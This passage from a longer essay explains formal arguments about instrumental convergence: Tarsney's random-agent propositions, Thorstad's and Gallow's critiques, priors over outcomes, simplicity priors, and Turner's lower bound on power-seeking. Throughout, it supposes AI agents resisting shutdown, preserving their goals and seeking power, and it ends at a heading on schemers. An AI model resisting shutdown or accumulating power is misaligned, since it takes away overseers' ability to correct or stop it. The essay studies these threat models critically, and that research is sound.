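Tarsney replaces rewards at every step with utilities for final outcomes, and environments with decision trees. A decision tree branches at the agent's choices and at chance events, and each path ends in an outcome. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, which assigns a probability to every outcome. We can therefore describe a position in the tree by the set of lotteries the agent could still get from it. With three outcomes, the lotteries are points in a triangle, where each corner makes one outcome certain, and a position is a region of that triangle.

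Tarsney defines a random agent as one that draws its utility function from an unknown distribution, maximises expected utility for that function, and breaks ties at random. The distribution must be symmetric. It must also be regular, meaning that it gives positive probability to every region of the space of utility functions that has any volume. Finally, it must give probability zero to utility functions that value all outcomes equally, because an agent with no preferences would hardly count as an agent.

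He then grades how strongly a kind of power predicts a choice between two positions. The predictions have to hold for every distribution that meets the conditions:

- **Weak** convergence: the agent is at least as likely to choose the position with more power as the other one.
- **Strict** convergence: it is more likely to choose the position with more power.
- **Absolute** convergence: it chooses that position with probability 1.

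These grades apply to a choice between two options, so "more likely than not to choose the more powerful position" could mean a probability of 51% or 99%.

### Having more lotteries to choose from

In the simplest sense of power, one position is more powerful than another if it offers all the same lotteries and some extra ones. Tarsney's Proposition 1 is that this kind of power is strictly but not absolutely convergent.

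Extra lotteries can't make the agent worse off, so it never strictly prefers the smaller set. To see that it sometimes strictly prefers the larger one, consider a lottery that is only in the larger set. Because the agent can randomise between strategies, the smaller set has no dents or holes, so a flat boundary can separate it from the extra lottery. That boundary corresponds to a utility function on which the extra lottery is better than anything in the smaller set. The same is true of slightly different utility functions, and regularity guarantees that their combined probability is positive. Otherwise the agent is indifferent and flips a coin, so overall it is more likely to choose the larger set.

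The option that keeps more outcomes available need not be much more likely to be chosen. Suppose an agent with a random goal chooses between keeping outcomes A, B and C available and keeping only A and B. If ties between outcomes have probability zero, C is its favourite with probability 1/3, in which case it keeps all three. Otherwise its favourite is available either way, so it flips a coin. It therefore keeps all three available with probability 2/3.

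A stronger kind of power requires the smaller set to lie in the interior of the larger one, so that any small enough change to a lottery in the smaller set gives a lottery in the larger set. Proposition 2 is that this kind of power is absolutely convergent. Every agent that is not indifferent between all outcomes can take its favourite lottery in the smaller set and shift a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. The new lottery is better and still lies in the larger set.

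Such an agent will also risk a bad outcome to reach the larger set, if the chance of that outcome is small enough.

Several classic convergent goals fit these definitions, at least roughly. An agent that survives could do nothing and get about the same lottery as if it had been destroyed, so survival adds to its options. An agent that receives free information can ignore it, so information doesn't remove any options. Money, energy and computing power might raise the chance of success at any aim, in which case Proposition 2 would cover them.

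Tarsney acknowledges that these results are elementary, and the philosopher Dmitri Gallow has complained that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. A more serious limit is that real choices rarely have this form, because most actions open some possibilities and close others. Someone who takes a powerful job loses the chance of a quiet year at home, so neither choice offers everything the other does.

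### Allowing for different outcomes

Tarsney next compares positions by how much the agent can bring about, regardless of which outcomes are involved. He allows the outcomes to be relabelled before comparing the sets of what the agent can bring about in each position. Being able to make outcome A certain then gives the agent as much power as being able to make outcome B certain, even though neither set contains the other.

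If one set contains a relabelled copy of another, plus something extra, the agent is at least as likely to choose the larger set. Symmetry makes the agent equally likely to prefer the original or the copy, and the extras can't make the larger set less appealing. But this kind of power is only weakly convergent (Proposition 3), because the extras might never change the agent's choice.

Tarsney's example has three outcomes. One option is a fixed lottery that gives them probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). The other lets the agent choose between two lotteries, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The third outcome always has a probability of 1/6, so the agent's decision depends only on whether it prefers the first outcome or the second. It takes the fixed lottery if it prefers the first and the option with a choice if it prefers the second. Adding the (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) lottery makes agents that prefer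 the second outcome better off, but it doesn't change which option any agent takes. A random agent is equally likely to take either option.

To get a strict result, Tarsney again requires spare room around the relabelled copy. Proposition 4 is that this kind of power is strictly but not absolutely convergent. Some agents only slightly prefer the smaller set to its relabelled copy. The larger set contains lotteries a little better than any in the copy, which is enough to make these agents choose the larger set instead. Since preferences between the smaller set and its copy were evenly balanced, this change means the larger set is preferred more often than the smaller one.

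Suppose the less powerful option is a fixed lottery that gives outcomes A, B and C chances of 60%, 20% and 20%. The more powerful option lets the agent pick from three lotteries, or any mixture of them:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | 30% | 55% | 15% |
| Lottery 2 | 15% | 70% | 15% |
| Lottery 3 | 15% | 55% | 30% |

An equal mixture of the three gives A, B and C probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%, which is the fixed lottery with A and B swapped. The agent can shift these probabilities in any direction by choosing a different mixture. An agent that wants only A still takes the fixed lottery, for a 60% chance instead of 30%. An agent that wants only B takes the more powerful option, and so does one that wants only C, which can raise its chance from 20% to 30%. If these three goals are equally likely, the agent takes the more powerful option with probability 2/3.

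### Easy to please or hard to please?

Tarsney's Proposition 5 is that no measure of power can assign a number to every position so that agents are always at least as likely to choose the position with the larger number. In fact, no ranking of any kind that covers all positions can be strictly convergent wherever it puts one position above another and weakly convergent wherever it ties them.

His proof compares two options that give the agent different kinds of influence. With four outcomes, *removal* lets the agent eliminate one outcome, which leaves each of the others with a probability of 1/3. *Boosting* lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, which leaves each of the others with 1/6.

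An agent that values one outcome at 0 and the rest at 1 gets an expected utility of 1 from removal and 5/6 from boosting, so it prefers removal. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 gets 1/3 from removal and 1/2 from boosting, so it prefers boosting. A symmetric prior can put nearly all its probability close to agents of either type, so it can make either choice almost certain while still meeting Tarsney's other conditions.

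An agent between these extremes prefers removal exactly when the gap between its worst and second-worst outcomes is larger than the gap between its second-best and best. If the utilities are independent and uniform, either gap is equally likely to be larger, so the agent has a 50% chance of preferring removal. If the squares of the utilities are uniform instead, high utilities are more common, and the chance rises to 63%. If the square roots are uniform, it falls to 31%. The choice of description matters again here, although it made no difference in the switch-off example.

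Tarsney considers a measure of power that looks promising. It averages, over every set of outcomes, the highest probability that the agent could give to that set. Removal and boosting both score 31/48. But an easily pleased agent and a demanding one would not treat them as equal, and the forecaster can't learn from their equal scores which agent to expect.

### Near-absolute power

Some positions are so powerful that this disagreement nearly disappears. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can get its favourite outcome, whatever that is, and no lottery is better for it. Every agent is therefore at least as well off with absolute power as in any other position.

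Absolute power is an idealisation, but nearly absolute power is nearly as good, because small changes in the available lotteries change expected utilities only slightly. Suppose an agent can give any one of the four outcomes a probability of 97%, leaving 1% for each of the others. The agent that wants only one outcome gets an expected utility of 0.97, far more than the 1/2 from boosting. The easily pleased agent gets 0.99 and slightly prefers removal, because its one bad outcome still has a 1% chance. Agents like this are rare on many priors. With independent uniform utilities, only about one agent in 2,000 would choose removal over this much control.

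The calculation changes if a failed attempt to gain absolute power leads to the agent's worst outcome. The agent that wants only one outcome would otherwise get 1/2 from boosting, so it makes the attempt whenever the chance of success is above 1/2. The easily pleased agent already gets everything it wants from removal, so it won't accept any chance of failure. Symmetry again doesn't determine which agent to expect.

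Tarsney recognises this. He expects near-absolute power to tempt most agents unless their other prospects are already very good or seeking power has serious downsides. In a world of many competing powers, where even the strongest can't hope for complete control, he thinks instrumental convergence might predict rather little. He would most like to know how likely an agent is to seek power when it has only a limited chance of success and failure would leave it much worse off, and he says that answering this requires a well-motivated prior.

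An agent can also have power in Tarsney's sense without reducing anyone else's. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each accept any topping another suggested, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Taking power from others helps an agent achieve its goals when their goals conflict with its own and they won't defer to it.

### Goals served and goals pursued

Thorstad finds two claims in Bostrom's thesis. He calls them Goal Realization, which is about what would help agents reach their goals, and Goal Pursuit, which is about what agents will do. Arguments for AI catastrophe require a third claim, that agents would probably pursue certain means so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad calls this Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

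The theorems do establish Goal Pursuit inside their models, where an agent's goal covers everything it values and it always acts on that goal. But the things they show agents pursuing, such as staying on or keeping options open, don't include power over humans. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others. Thorstad objects that power in their sense is just being in a good position to achieve one's goals, and those goals could equally be to benefit humanity or save the whales.

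Thorstad's more basic objection is to the use of permutations. Suppose an agent in the eight-state environment values shutdown at 3, both rooms on the left at 2, both rooms on the right at 1, and everything else at 0. It shuts down. If it maximises average reward, shutdown is its single best place to end up on about 19% of the rearrangements of these values, and ties for best on another 9%. He doesn't think this makes the agent lucky to have these values. The agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them, and whether it could easily have had different ones depends on how it came to have these.

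He illustrates this with a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives someone who would rob her, but that doesn't mean he could easily have turned out that way with different parents or a different upbringing. If we add blackmail and murder to the options, most rearrangements of the values favour a crime, but that hardly makes him more likely to have become a criminal.

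Thorstad (2024) made a related objection in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. We want to know what will happen given the choices that AI designers make, not what would happen if they used no judgment. A theorem that ignores those choices can show at most that designers should use judgment.

The best reply is that the theorems describe what to expect if one knows nothing that favours some outcomes over others, not how training works. Turner and colleagues expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking only "in the absence of prior information", and immediately add that "we have prior information". Tarsney says he has given no argument that the goals of real AI systems will be anything close to random. *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* likewise argues that predicting bad outcomes requires a view of how AI will tend to select plans, not just facts about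 the possible plans.

On this reading, Thorstad's objection leaves the mathematics untouched but rules out a common use of it. It would be a mistake to conclude from the vote among rearrangements that most systems trained in practice will resist shutdown. A forecaster can still use symmetry for the part of the problem where information runs out. Suppose they are 90% confident that training will produce an agent that prefers to switch off, and use a symmetric prior for the remaining 10%. With 999 other outcomes available and no ties, the probability of a shutdown is

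0.9 + 0.1 × 1/1000 = 0.9001

Nearly all of that comes from their confidence in training. Symmetry accounts for the prediction that if training fails, the agent will almost certainly stay on.

Even there, symmetry is a substantive assumption about how alignment fails. Thorstad notes that an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. Its values would be close to those its designers wanted, and it might accept shutdown as readily as an aligned AI would. A symmetric prior gives those values the same probability as any rearrangement of them, including one that ranks shutdown last.

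## Decide which outcomes the agent can care about

A symmetric prior treats every outcome on a list alike, so it is symmetric only relative to that list. In the switch-off example, the list contained three outcomes (off, A and B), and the agent switched off with probability 1/3. Suppose the agent can also leave any one of ten messages on its screen before it switches off, and the forecaster counts each message as a separate outcome. The list then has twelve outcomes, ten of which involve switching off. Each is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, so the agent switches off with probability 10/12, or about 83%.

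The forecaster may have known about the messages from the start but considered them too trivial to list. If switching off can lead to m outcomes and the alternative can lead to n, the probability of switching off is m/(m + n), so someone can push the prediction as close to 0 or 1 as they like by dividing the outcomes on one side finely enough. Dividing an outcome changes the prediction because it adds outcomes to rank, whereas rescaling the utilities did not change it.

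The 83% figure also holds only if the agent cares about the messages and chooses among them. If it doesn't care, all ten have the same utility and the probability of switching off is 1/3 again. If it cares but a random number generator picks the message, switching off is a lottery over ten outcomes. Good and bad messages then tend to cancel out, and with independent uniform utilities the probability is only 26%.

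Decision theorists know this difficulty from the Laplace Rule, which applies the principle of indifference to the possible states of the world. Gustafsson's *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* discusses how the rule's recommendations depend on what counts as one state.

### Dreamland

Thorstad raises the same problem for Turner and colleagues' eight-state environment by replacing its single shutdown state with a network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other, but it can never leave. Each state corresponds to a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

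Dreamland needs only three states to contain a copy of everything the agent could do on the right side of the environment. By Turner and colleagues' theorem, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function then favour Dreamland as favour the right side. This holds for impatient agents too. With a hundred states, an agent that maximises average reward has a 96% to 97% probability of entering Dreamland under every symmetric prior without ties.

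Thorstad considers two ways to defend the theorem and thinks both have problems. Defenders can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers could easily remove the danger by teaching their agents that Dreamland exists. Or defenders can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the states of Dreamland are much the same and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy for this answer. But if replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of states wouldn't change the agent's behaviour, we can't have learned much about that behaviour from the fact that shutdown is a single state.

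Accepting Dreamland may be harder than he suggests. Building a hundred ways of counting sheep doesn't make an agent care which one it is in. The 96% figure applies to agents whose rewards vary as much within Dreamland as outside it, and a designer who could produce such agents at will would already have much control over their goals.

The other response is better, though it abandons the simple count of states. A defender can say that the states in Dreamland resemble one another while those outside it differ in many ways, so most of the *dissimilar* outcomes still lie outside. That may well be true, but it is a claim about which outcomes an agent would find similar, and such a claim can't be derived from symmetry.

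### Gallow's random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an advanced AI's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks what would follow. He treats outcomes as "worlds", or complete ways things might turn out, and first decides how much information a world contains.

In a small-world decision, at least one world could result from more than one act. This never happens in a grand-world decision, because each world includes which act the agent chose. Suppose that for every world, an agent has an act that is certain to bring it about, and that the agent also has one act with an unpredictable result. In the small-world version, no desires make the unpredictable act strictly best, because the agent can pick its favourite world. In the grand-world version, the agent might enjoy not knowing what comes next, and so prefer the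 unpredictable act to all the others.

Gallow thinks grand worlds are the right choice for arguments about catastrophe. An agent that mainly wants to calculate the digits of π might prefer to keep calculating rather than stop to turn humanity's atoms into something useful, and a model should not rule out that preference in advance.

He then puts three main conditions on the prior. Every world has the same expected desirability, μ. Each world's desirability is as likely to be a given amount above μ as the same amount below it. Learning how desirable some worlds are reveals nothing about how desirable the others are.

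He proves from these conditions that the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts with different expected consequences. This is because reversing all the agent's desires around μ reverses its preference between the acts, and the prior gives both sets of desires the same probability. The result applies to a choice between a plan to shut down and a plan to take over the world, however elaborate the takeover.

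Even odds for each pair do not imply equal odds when there are three or more acts. If the desirabilities also follow one normal distribution, the agent favours acts that leave less to chance. Gallow measures this by

‖P‖ = √( P(W₁)² + P(W₂)² + … )

where P(W₁), P(W₂) and so on are the probabilities of the worlds that might follow the act. The measure is 1 if the result is certain, and 1/2 if four worlds are equally likely. Suppose an agent can choose one act with a certain result or either of two acts that each lead to four equally likely worlds. It picks the certain act with probability 40% and each of the others with probability 30%. The average of four random values is usually close to μ, while a single value is more often extreme. For the same reason, the certain act is also the worst of the three 40% of the time.

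Gallow doubts that this bias leads to the things on Bostrom's list. An agent that enhances its own intelligence will find its later choices harder to foresee. A world without humans might be more predictable, but the outcome of a plan to eliminate them depends on how they fight back. He also warns that an act can be more likely than the alternatives and still be unlikely.

His last general result is that, in a grand-world decision with n acts, the agent chooses any given act with probability at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four. The probability is lowest for acts that leave so much to chance that their expected utility is almost sure to be close to μ. Such an act is best only when all the others fall below μ, which is as likely as getting n − 1 tails in a row. With ten acts the lower bound is about 0.2%, so it gives little assurance that an agent with many options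 will choose to shut down.

### Waiting and Russian roulette

Many choices only make sense as part of a longer plan. In Gallow's Take or Wait game, the agent sees a different prize each day and can take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are thirty prizes and the agent must eventually take one, it has thirty possible plans, and in 29 of them it waits on the first day. Each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, so the probability that it waits on the first day is 29/30. Gallow accepts this as a real bias towards choices that allow more choices later.

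He denies that it amounts to self-preservation. Suppose the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, and all the others start with a round of roulette.

With a single round, the agent has two plans and is equally likely to prefer either. With up to two rounds, and independent normally distributed values for each way the game can end, it plays at the start with probability 64%, and further rounds raise this. The probability rises because stopping after one round is listed as a different outcome from stopping straight away, and surviving a second round as different again. If the only outcomes listed are alive and dead, the agent plays only if it would rather be dead, which has probability 50% however many rounds there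 are.

The example shows that a bias towards later choices can conflict with survival. It is weaker evidence about real agents, because it assumes an agent is no more likely to mind being shot than to welcome it. Most goals that require the agent to do something afterwards would favour the safe option, but a prior that assigns a value to each ending independently leaves this out.

### Why Gallow and Tarsney disagree about power

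Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis is mostly false, while Tarsney finds that it contains an important truth. Their mathematics is compatible, but they make different choices about what counts as an outcome, what to compare and what to call power.

Tarsney lets different positions lead to the same outcomes, so survival can only add to an agent's options. In a grand-world decision, surviving and doing nothing is a different outcome from being destroyed, and the agent may care about the difference. No position then offers all the outcomes available from another.

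In Gallow's example of an agent deciding whether to keep its desires, the share of agents that keep them depends on which outcomes they can care about. An agent that keeps its desires can choose between prizes a and b. If it changes them, its new desires will lead it to take a. When agents care only about the prize, half prefer b and keep their desires. The other half get the prize they prefer either way and flip a coin, so 75% of all agents keep their desires. When agents can also care about the change itself, they have three outcomes to value instead of two: keeping and getting a, keeping and getting b, and changing and getting a. If the values of these outcomes are independent and follow the same distribution, 67% of agents keep their desires.

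The two figures are close, but a tiny reward for changing would affect them differently. It would persuade all the indifferent agents in the small-world version, lowering the 75% to 50%, but would barely change the grand-world version's 67%. Before the reward is offered, however, no agents in the small-world version strictly prefer to change, while a third of those in the grand-world version do.

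At the end of his paper, Tarsney considers agents that have preferences about their own actions. He agrees that such preferences would rule out certainty about what an agent will do, since it might dislike almost any kind of act enough to avoid it. But a forecaster who knows nothing about the agent's preferences has no more reason to expect an aversion to seeking power than an attraction to it. He therefore thinks such agents might still choose the more powerful position more often than not, as the agents that keep their desires do. The odds get closer to even as an agent's preferences about its own actions get stronger.

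Gallow's prior also assumes more than Tarsney's does. Tarsney allows for a world of easily pleased or demanding agents, so he can't say whether an agent would rather remove one of four outcomes or boost one. Gallow's conditions rule out a bias in either direction. If both positions lead to the same four outcomes, reversing all the agent's desires turns a preference for removal into a preference for boosting, so each has a probability of 50%.

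The largest difference is between comparing whole plans and comparing first moves. A commenter on Gallow's draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, argued that most randomly drawn goals would lead an agent to gain technology and resources early and use them later. Gallow replied that there are two opposing biases. More plans begin by gaining power, which favours power, but those plans often leave more to chance, which counts against it. He had "no idea" which bias would be stronger in the commenter's scenario.

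This position is reasonable given his assumptions, and it makes "mostly false" sound too strong. The commenter answered that nearly every optimal plan might begin by improving technology even if any two plans were equally likely to be preferred. Take or Wait has this structure. The agent is as likely to prefer taking the first prize as any other single plan, but it will almost certainly wait. So even odds between individual plans don't show that agents are as likely to pass up power as to seek it.

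The commenter also described a case in which neither bias applies. An agent makes many small changes, and better technology lets it make the same number of larger ones. Whether the technology helps depends on how values vary from state to state. Suppose small changes can reach two neighbouring states and large changes can reach two distant ones. If all four values are independent and follow the same distribution, the agent is equally likely to prefer either kind of change. If the neighbours have the same value and the distant states don't, the agent prefers large changes with probability 2/3, because they let it choose between two values instead of one.

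### Goals about everything the agent does

A grand world includes the agent's choice of act. If a forecaster also lets the agent care about every action it ever takes, the agent's tendency to keep options open can disappear.

Suppose an agent presses one of four coloured buttons each minute for ten minutes, and a lamp changes to that colour. If it presses red in the first minute, it also disconnects the panel, and the lamp stays red whatever it presses afterwards. A symmetric prior without ties gives very different predictions, depending on the list:

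| What distinguishes outcomes | Outcomes after disconnecting | Outcomes after staying connected | Probability of disconnecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final colour, and whether the panel works | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Every colour shown, in order | 1 | 786,432 | about 0.0001% |
| Every button pressed, in order | 262,144 | 786,432 | 25% |

An agent that pressed buttons at random would also disconnect the panel 25% of the time. If goals can depend on every press, a disconnected agent still has as many sequences of presses to choose from as an agent that began with green. Under most of these goals, the agent has no reason to prefer control over the lamp, and its presses would look random to an observer.

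This depends on the agent surviving to press the buttons. If the first red press destroys it, the later presses never happen, and the probability falls back to about one in 786,000. The same prior predicts that agents almost always avoid being destroyed but don't mind being locked in a box where their actions have no effect.

Limiting goals to states of the world doesn't reliably avoid the problem, because a state can include records of earlier events. If a camera films the buttons and keeps filming after the panel fails, the final state includes footage of every press, so a goal that depends on the final state can depend on all the presses.

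The usual reply is that realistic goals have much more structure than a utility function drawn at random over sequences of presses, which is a table of more than a million unrelated numbers. Nobody would write such a goal down, and it is hard to see why training would produce one. People want a green lamp, or a lamp that flashes when the phone rings, and these goals depend on almost none of the differences between sequences.

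This is a good reason to reject the list of button presses, but giving the agent a structured goal doesn't automatically restore the tendency to stay connected. Suppose the agent gives each colour a fixed score and adds up the scores over the ten minutes. If every ranking of the four colours is equally likely, red is its favourite with probability 1/4, so there is again a 25% chance that it is happy to disconnect the panel and leave the lamp red. An agent that wants the lamp to match whatever colour its user names each minute would instead stay connected, unless it expected to hear only "red". Because these structured goals lead to different behaviour, a forecaster has to say which ones are likely.

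### Similar outcomes, similar values

Assuming that an agent's desires for different outcomes are independent causes problems even when the list of outcomes is sensible. The AI researcher Nora Belrose was inclined to agree with Gallow's conclusion but objected that his prior ignores how similar some worlds are. An agent that loves one future will probably love another that differs from it by a single grain of sand.

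Suppose the agent can switch off or stay on and choose among nine outcomes. If all ten values are independent and follow the same distribution, off is best with probability 1/10. If the nine staying-on outcomes have the same value, the agent really has two options, and the probability is 1/2. If they form three groups of three, with one value per group, it is 1/4. For values that follow a normal distribution, the change is gradual:

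| Correlation between any two staying-on outcomes | Probability that off is best |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 21% |
| 0.9 | 37% |
| 1 | 50% |

In this table, the value of being off is independent of the values of the other nine outcomes. If it were correlated with each of them as strongly as they are with one another, the answer would go back to 10%, because all ten outcomes would again be interchangeable under the prior. So Belrose's objection applies to Tarsney's symmetry condition as well as to Gallow's independence assumption. Tarsney doesn't assume independence, but his condition still prevents some pairs of outcomes from being more closely related than others.

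If the agent's desires are correlated, Gallow's even odds between two acts still hold as long as reversing all the desires together leaves the prior unchanged. But the bias towards leaving less to chance can disappear. For example, if the four worlds that might follow an uncertain act have the same value, averaging their values makes no difference, and that act is as likely to be best as one with a certain result.

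Correlation can make shutdown more or less likely, depending on which outcomes resemble each other and which of them the agent can reach. Correlation among the ten messages lowers the probability of shutdown below 83%. Correlation also gives the agent that changes the world a reason to want better technology.

When another commenter doubted that the model was informative about reality, Gallow answered that he had used the most natural distribution he could find, to be charitable to the convergence thesis, and that critics should say which one they prefer. That is a fair challenge to anyone who claims that "most" goals favour power. One alternative suggested in the comments on his draft was a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that can make nearby points have similar values. But the forecaster would then have to judge how similar any two worlds are.

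The exchange is worth making because the prediction then depends less on trivial details of the list, such as whether the forecaster lists the ten messages separately. Suppose the values are normally distributed and those of any two messages have a correlation of 0.99. The agent then switches off with probability 38%, close to the 33% for a single off outcome and far from the 83% for ten unrelated ones.

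### Tests for a list of outcomes

*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) argues that standard decision theory assumes its description of a problem already includes everything relevant to the agent. A forecaster therefore can't use the theory to judge whether the description is a good one, and has to rely on evidence about the agent instead. For example, two messages the agent could leave on a screen should be listed as separate outcomes if it would give something up to leave one rather than the other, but as a single outcome if it can't tell them apart or always treats them as interchangeable.

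Adding detail to the outcomes whenever a prediction fails doesn't solve the problem, because enough detail can excuse any pattern of choices. The philosopher John Broome imagines Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, staying home to visiting Rome, and mountaineering to staying home. His preferences seem to go in a circle. But they don't if staying home after refusing a mountain trip, which feels cowardly, is a different outcome from staying home after refusing Rome. Broome saw that distinguishing outcomes this way can make the requirements of rationality empty, as Filipović explains in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*.

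A list of outcomes for predicting AI behaviour can be uninformative in the same way. If an agent can care about any sequence of moves, almost all possible goals would have led a chess program that won a thousand games in a row to play differently. Its wins would then look like an enormous coincidence. A list that makes the regular behaviour of existing programs look so unlikely is a poor guide to how future programs will behave.

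The forecaster should also describe the futures in which the agent is shut down in as much detail as those in which it stays on. People will still build cities and hold elections after a shutdown, but the agent will no longer influence them. A list with hundreds of futures for staying on and only one for shutdown leaves out these differences. If the agent stays on, it can choose among the futures it is able to bring about, whereas shutdown gives it a single lottery over the futures that might follow. This difference in control is a better reason to expect agents to avoid shutdown than an incomplete list is, but it is only as strong as the agent's actual control.

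Finally, the forecaster can add a near-copy of an outcome and repeat the calculation. If adding a second on-screen message that differs from the first by one comma raises the probability of shutdown from 1/3 to 1/2, the prior implies that the comma matters to the agent as much as the difference between A and B.

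## Decide whether simpler goals are more probable

A simplicity prior gives less probability to goals with longer descriptions. It would be odd for an AI to care about a comma in an on-screen message, or about the exact order in which it presses ten coloured buttons, partly because such goals take so much writing to specify. The prior does not keep the symmetry of the earlier theorems, because wanting outcome A may be easier to describe than wanting outcome B. The forecaster has to choose a language for the descriptions and decide what they should describe. Researchers who chose differently have used simplicity to argue both for and against expecting deceptive AI.

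### Half the probability for each extra bit

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short program can print zero a million times. A million coin flips almost always have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that outputs them is much shorter than the list of flips itself.

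We can write a goal as a program too, one that takes an outcome and returns its utility. For the agent with the coloured buttons, "1 if the lamp ends up green, otherwise 0" is a line of code. A goal that gives each of the 1,048,576 possible sequences of presses a 0 or a 1 at random needs a table of about a million bits. If K(g) is the length of the shortest program for goal g, the usual simplicity prior is

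P(g) ∝ 2^−K(g)

so each extra bit halves the probability. Take the switch-off example, and let the agent want only one of the three outcomes. If the shortest programs for wanting off, A and B are 10, 11 and 13 bits long, their probabilities are in the ratio 8 : 4 : 1, and the agent switches off with probability 8/13, or 62%. If wanting off takes 13 bits and the other two take 10 and 11, the probability is 8%. Symmetry gave 1/3.

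Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior of this kind in 1964 as a general method of prediction. As Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, explains, it adds up every program that produces a given string x, and not only the shortest:

M(x) = Σ 2^−length(p)

The sum covers each program p whose output begins with x, except those that only add unused bits to another program. M(x) is roughly the probability that a computer will print x if coin flips determine its program. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever print x.

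A simplicity prior makes each strange goal very improbable, but it can still be quite likely that the agent has *some* strange goal, because there are so many. For example, there are about 2^1,000,000 random tables over button presses, each with a tiny probability. Any program that starts with an instruction to read a table from the rest of its input, and continues with random bits, produces one of them. If the instruction takes 100 bits, the random tables have a combined probability of about 2^−100, the same as a single goal with a 100-bit description.

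### The choice of language

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Defenders of Kolmogorov complexity usually reply with the invariance theorem. For any two general-purpose languages U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

The proof is that any program in V can run in U with an interpreter for V in front of it, so c is the length of the interpreter. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives LISP and Python as an example, and says the constant may be large but is irrelevant for long enough strings.

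A goal's description may be short enough that the choice of language changes which goal is more probable. Suppose goal A takes 30 bits to describe in one language and goal B takes 40, which makes A 1,024 times as probable. A second language adds 20 bits to A's description and none to B's. B is now 1,024 times as probable as A, so the ratio has changed by a factor of 2^20, or about a million. Twenty bits is less than three characters of ordinary text, and an interpreter for a real programming language is far longer.

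The theorem doesn't limit how large c can be over all pairs of languages. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to reverse the complexity ranking of any two strings by designing a language with a very short command for the more complex one. Sterkenburg (2026) notes in *Solomonoff induction* that the difference in a single string's complexity between two languages can be "literally anything". Someone could make "what the users want" the simplest goal by giving it a one-character command.

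Defenders have a better answer when there is a lot of data. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that the choice of language matters only for short sequences, and that one can avoid even this problem by putting all existing scientific knowledge in front of the sequence. For a sequence that follows a computable rule, a Solomonoff predictor makes a limited number of mistakes, and changing the language changes that limit only by a constant. This limit is less helpful for forecasting the goal of one AI that nobody has built, because the forecaster makes a single prediction, which could be one of those mistakes. Existing knowledge would help to the extent that it covers how AI systems acquire goals, but the forecast would then depend mostly on that knowledge rather than on the simplicity of the goals.

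Nobody can compute the Solomonoff prior, so anyone who wants numbers has to use an approximation. Neth also finds that computable approximations in different languages don't always converge, however much data they get.

The trouble is worse for AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses a Solomonoff prior to choose its actions. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that some languages make AIXI misbehave drastically. It doesn't explore enough to discover its mistake, so more time doesn't correct the bias. Accepting only languages with a short interpreter in some reference language might exclude these, but one would still have to choose the reference language, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) points out.

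### A minimum for power-seeking

Some results hold in every language, up to a constant. Alex Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorems, derived one using the eight-state environment, where going right leaves more options than going left. His result relies on the swap that turns every reward function favouring left into one favouring right.

A program for the swapped reward function can consist of the program for the original plus instructions for the swap. It is therefore at most K + c bits longer, where K is the complexity of the permutation and c is the length of the code that joins the two parts. No two reward functions become the same function after the swap. Adding up their probabilities gives

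P(power-seeking) ≥ 2^−(K + c) × P(not power-seeking)

If every goal is one or the other, this puts a minimum on the probability of power-seeking:

| K + c | Minimum probability of power-seeking |
|---|---|
| 1 bit | 33% |
| 3 bits | 11% |
| 10 bits | 0.1% |
| 20 bits | 0.0001% |
| 100 bits | about 10^−30 |

With 3 bits, a forecaster who uses a simplicity prior can't consistently put the probability at 5%, but with 100 bits the bound rules out no probability that anyone would want to give. For eight states, 16 bits are enough to pick out any permutation from a numbered list, and the code that joins the parts adds more. For a million states, picking out an arbitrary permutation takes about 18 million bits. K is small only if the environment has a pattern that makes the permutation easy to describe, such as two identical wings of a building. Turner at first took c to be the same for every environment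 but later corrected this, because a program that searches for the right permutation needs a description of the environment.

Some goals give an agent no reason to seek or avoid power. The simplest reward function, for example, gives every state the same reward. A simplicity prior might put much of its probability on functions like this, and the minimum would then apply only to the remaining probability.

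Turner expects the true probability to be well above the minimum, because many other permutations also turn reward functions that favour left into ones that favour right. That is plausible, but the proof doesn't show that power-seeking is more likely than not. A language with short names for the goals that favour left could make power-seeking rare. Turner still thinks the mathematics is correct but now sees little practical relevance to AI alignment, partly because the reward function used to train a system is not the system's goal.

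### Simple goals for schemers

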